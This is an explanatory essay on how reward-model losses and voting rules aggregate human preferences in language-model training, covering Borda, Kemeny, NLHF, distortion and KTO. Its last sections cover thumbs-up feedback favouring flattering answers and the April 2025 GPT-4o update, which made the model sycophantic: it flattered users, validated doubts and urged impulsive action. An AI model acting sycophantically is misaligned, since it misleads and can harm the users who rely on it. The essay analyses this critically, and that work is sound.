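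One rater's choice does not reliably show what most raters prefer. Suppose a different randomly chosen rater labels each pair in the example. B beats both rivals 40% of the time, and A does so 36% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three responses tie. B therefore comes first more often than A, although A is the Condorcet winner. If a reward model learns from thousands of similar prompts labelled this way, its scores will tend to follow each response's average share of wins, which is the Borda count.

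An and colleagues propose a smooth loss that is meant to apply Copeland's rule without a separate majority vote. The loss levels off when the score difference is large, so increasing an already large difference changes it little. They prove that it follows the majority on any single pair. But across several pairs, each pair still counts in proportion to the size of its majority. As the loss approaches a step function, the scores that minimize it therefore follow Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements with raters. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules give the same ranking unless the majorities form a cycle. In the 23-voter cycle from earlier, Kemeny's rule puts B first, while Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie.

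### Uneven sampling and near-duplicates

The Borda result holds only if every response is compared with the same mix of alternatives. Otherwise, the developer's choice of which pairs to show can decide the winner. Suppose the developer in the 60–40 example never shows B and C together. The other two pairs both split 60–40 for A, so A scores 0.41 higher than both B and C. B and C tie, although every rater prefers B to C. If the developer shows B with C a third as often as each of the other pairs, A and B tie. If B and C are compared more often than that, B wins.

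At the point where A and B tie, A has won 60% of its comparisons and B only 55%. Their scores are equal because the Bradley–Terry loss accounts for the strength of rivals, and B has mostly faced A, which is stronger than C. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) test a simpler loss that ignores the strength of rivals. They split each pair into two records, label the winner good and the loser bad, and train a classifier to predict the label from one response alone. If each response's score can be set freely, this method ranks responses by their raw share of wins. The ranking agrees with the Borda count if rivals are evenly mixed, but here it would put A ahead of B.

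In Sun and colleagues' experiments, reward models of this type usually did better than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong. However, the experiments used an existing reward model to simulate the raters, so all the labels reflected one set of preferences with random errors. The results don't show which loss is better when raters have different preferences.

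Near-duplicates also change the mix of rivals, as the copy B′ did in the earlier Borda example. If a developer adds three near-copies of A to the 60–40 example, and raters split evenly between A and each copy, A overtakes B by 54% to 52%. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Procaccia and others published in 2025. It weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies nearer to it than to any other candidate, then multiplies the loss for each pair by the weights of its two responses. If A and its copies together have the same weight as B alone and as C alone, B wins again.

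The remedy works only if raters judge similar responses similarly and the developer has a good measure of similarity. Two answers that differ only in the word "not" have opposite meanings, but a measure based on wording would treat them as copies.

### When one function has to score every response

It is unrealistic to assume that each response's score can vary freely because, as Sun and colleagues point out, most responses appear in only one comparison. A reward model has to infer a response's score from features the response shares with others. If the model can't represent the ranking that the voting rule would produce, it will produce a different one.

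Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a simple case in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is that feature multiplied by a weight. The model can produce only two of the six possible rankings, lowest to highest or highest to lowest, so it can never put the middle response first.

Suppose the feature is length, and A, B and C in the 100-rater profile are short, medium and long. The Bradley–Terry loss puts B first with unconstrained scores, but puts C first when the reward must be proportional to length, even though B beats C by 65 to 35. The straight line that best fits the mean grades also puts C first, predicting 2.46 for A, 2.58 for B and 2.71 for C.

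#### Ignoring a unanimous preference

In that example, 25 raters like medium length best, which a linear reward can't express. But even if every rater's own ranking follows a linear reward, the reward model can rank Y above Z when all of them prefer Z. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for a broad class of losses that includes Bradley–Terry. With free scores, the Bradley–Terry loss never causes this reversal, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score.

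Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the cause in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* using an example with one rater. In the table's numerical version, each response has two features, which the rater weights at 0.5 and 1. The developer fits the model's weights with the Bradley–Terry loss but requires their squares to sum to one. The weights that minimize the loss are then 0.998 and 0.055.

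| Response | Features | Rater's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Z | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The rater prefers Z to Y, but the model ranks Y higher. X differs from Y and Z mainly in the first feature, so putting weight on that feature reduces the loss on both comparisons involving X. Y and Z are so alike that ordering them correctly hardly reduces the loss. In this example, the developer limited the weights. Disagreement among several raters has a similar effect, because large weights produce confident predictions, which incur a high loss when raters disagree.

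Taking majority labels first doesn't solve the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any method that produces a linear reward and uses only the winner of each majority contest can also go against a unanimous preference. They offer an alternative that fills the ranking from the top, following Copeland's rule as far as a linear reward and the unanimous preferences allow. (Nasipuri and colleagues report an incorrect value in the proof for loss-based methods, but say that it can be corrected without changing the result.)

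A more flexible model doesn't fully solve the problem either. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks of any fixed width with limits on their weights. But their construction needs more responses as the model becomes more flexible, from eight responses to one prompt for polynomials of degree two to 112 for degree ten. They also show that linear rewards respect unanimous preferences under idealised conditions, where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. Even then, the rewards can go against a consistent majority ranking.

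These proofs show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. In the constructed examples, the response that everyone prefers is almost identical to the one that beats it, so choosing the wrong one may do little harm. The linear model also assumes fixed features, whereas developers often train the features along with the final weights. Nasipuri and colleagues provide some evidence from real preferences, using a dataset with labels from individual raters. A linear reward they trained to violate fewer unanimous and majority preferences had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Since both rewards are linear, the Bradley–Terry loss must account for some of the violations.

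#### Cycles that no score can represent

A score also can't represent a cycle, however flexible the model is. If two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, giving all three the same score minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that richer features can make this problem worse, because when a model can tell more responses apart, the preferences it has to fit contain more cycles. They report that an intermediate number of features often fit the preference data best.

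A model given extra features can ignore them and produce the same scores, so its best possible fit can't be worse. In the cycle, a model that can't distinguish A from C also does best by giving all three responses equal scores. If extra features worsen the fit in practice, the cause must be something else, such as limited data or imperfect training.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) handles cycles by avoiding scores. It looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in pairwise comparisons. The corresponding voting rule is maximal lotteries. If there is a Condorcet winner, this rule always chooses that response, so it picks A in the 60–40 example. In the 23-voter cycle, it chooses A 27% of the time, B 64% and C 9%.

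### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

Pairwise choices pooled across raters don't determine the results of the other ballots. Suppose half the raters rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B, every pair still splits evenly, but B is now the favourite of half the raters and A is nobody's. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* points out that no method can recover plurality totals from such data.

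Strength of preference is also largely missing. Some information about it can remain if raters choose more consistently when they care more. In the model that Gölz and colleagues use, each rater values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, where the scores are her values multiplied by β (a different β from the one above). A higher β makes raters more consistent. Suppose β is 10, and 69% of raters value A at 0.1 and B at 0, while 31% value A at 0 and B at 1. Raters in the larger group choose A 73% of the time, and those in the smaller group almost never do, so A wins 50.4% of the choices. But the average value of B is 0.31 and that of A is only 0.069, so choosing A loses more than three-quarters of the average value that B would provide.

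The developer can't detect this from the choices. A would also win 50.4% of the time if every rater valued it very slightly more than B, and then A would be the right choice. Adding raters doesn't help, because the two populations produce the same data.

#### Distortion

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average value to the average value the method achieves. In the example, the ratio is about 4.5. They prove that with one comparison per rater, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 when β is large. This lower bound rises with β because a rater who nearly always chooses her favourite reveals little about how much she prefers it.

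NLHF reaches this limit, so no method based on such data has a better worst case. The Borda count's distortion is at least about β and at most a multiple of β². The gap between NLHF and RLHF is larger when the developer limits how far the language model can move from its starting point, as is usual in RLHF. NLHF's distortion stays at about β/2, but RLHF's can grow exponentially with β. If the two responses in each pair are correlated instead of independent, β no longer limits RLHF's distortion.

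This is a good theoretical argument for NLHF, but the results describe worst cases and don't estimate how much benefit real systems lose. NLHF also doesn't recover strength of preference. In the two-response example, it chooses A, as RLHF does.

#### Collecting more than one choice

A developer can reduce the problem by collecting more from each rater. Halpern and colleagues describe studies showing that two comparisons per rater can be enough to work out the mix of preferences in a population, if rewards are linear and some other conditions hold. Asking raters to pick the best of three responses can serve a similar purpose. The time a rater takes to decide may also help, since it can indicate how strongly she prefers one response.

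Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* for measuring the strength of preferences directly. A developer may have to choose between a model that corrects a factual error on one prompt and a model that improves the style on another, and raters' choices between responses to the same prompt don't show which improvement matters more. Whitfill and Slocum collected 25,000 judgements of how much people would pay for a better response. Adding these to training gave better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard than using choices alone.

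#### Whether strengths are comparable

The main reply is that measured strengths, like grades, may not be comparable between raters. In the example with A and B, A is the better choice if the larger group cares as much as the smaller one but avoids high numbers.

The objection also applies to distortion, which uses the best average value as its standard. An average is meaningful only if a gain of 0.1 for one rater equals a gain of 0.1 for another, so someone who rejects comparisons between raters has no reason to accept that standard. Willingness to pay gives everyone the same unit, but a dollar usually matters less to a rich rater than to a poor one.

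This reply is weaker against Whitfill and Slocum's example of two prompts, because a single rater can say, using only her own scale, whether the corrected fact or the better style matters more to her. It is therefore easier to justify using strength of preference to prioritize one person's judgements than to decide between people who disagree.

### Training on thumbs

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the most common form of approval data, and developers don't always train on them with the logistic loss. A popular alternative, KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), trains the language model directly on responses marked desirable or undesirable, without pairs or a separate reward model.

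KTO's score for a response is r = log(new probability / original probability), which is positive if training has made the response more likely. The method compares r with a reference point z, an estimate of how far the model has moved on average. A desirable response contributes

λ_D / (1 + e^(−β(r − z)))

to the total that training maximises, and an undesirable one contributes

λ_U / (1 + e^(β(r − z))).

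The developer chooses the weights λ_D and λ_U, and β controls how quickly the curves level off.

If a share *a* of raters approve a response and we hold z fixed, raising r increases the total when *a*λ_D is greater than (1 − *a*)λ_U and reduces it otherwise. With equal weights, the dividing line is 50% approval, so KTO works more like a majority vote on each response than like an approval count. In the 100-rater profile with a threshold of 3, it makes B more likely and both A and C less likely. If λ_D is twice λ_U, the line falls to 33%, and KTO raises the scores of all three. KTO pushes harder on a response with 95% approval than on one with 55%, but in the same direction. With the logistic loss, the model learns the approval shares instead.

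Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat preference-based methods on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In much of this testing, however, they made the binary labels by splitting preference pairs, as Sun and colleagues did. A "desirable" label then means that a rater preferred that response to the other one in the pair, not that the rater found it acceptable. Even if both responses are excellent, one is still labeled undesirable. These tests show that KTO can learn from binary labels, but not how well real approval ballots work.

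Most real users also never click thumbs up or down. A model trained with the logistic loss learns the share of approvals among those who do, which may differ from the share of users who were satisfied. Suppose 1,000 users see a flattering answer, another 1,000 see a candid one, and 60% of each group are satisfied. In both groups, 5% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. Satisfied users click thumbs up 4% of the time after the flattering answer but only 2% of the time after the candid one. The flattering answer therefore gets 24 thumbs up and 20 down, or 55% approval, while the candid one gets 12 up and 20 down, or 38%. The model learns to score the flattering answer higher, although both answers satisfied the same number of users.

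#### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and described the causes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that this probably amplified the model's sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal,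 which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

The account reports no test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much the signal contributed. It also doesn't show that the binary format was at fault, since the same users might have given flattering answers higher grades or chosen them in pairwise comparisons. In small trials before the release, users seemed to like the new model, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company released the model based on the user trials and its other evaluations.
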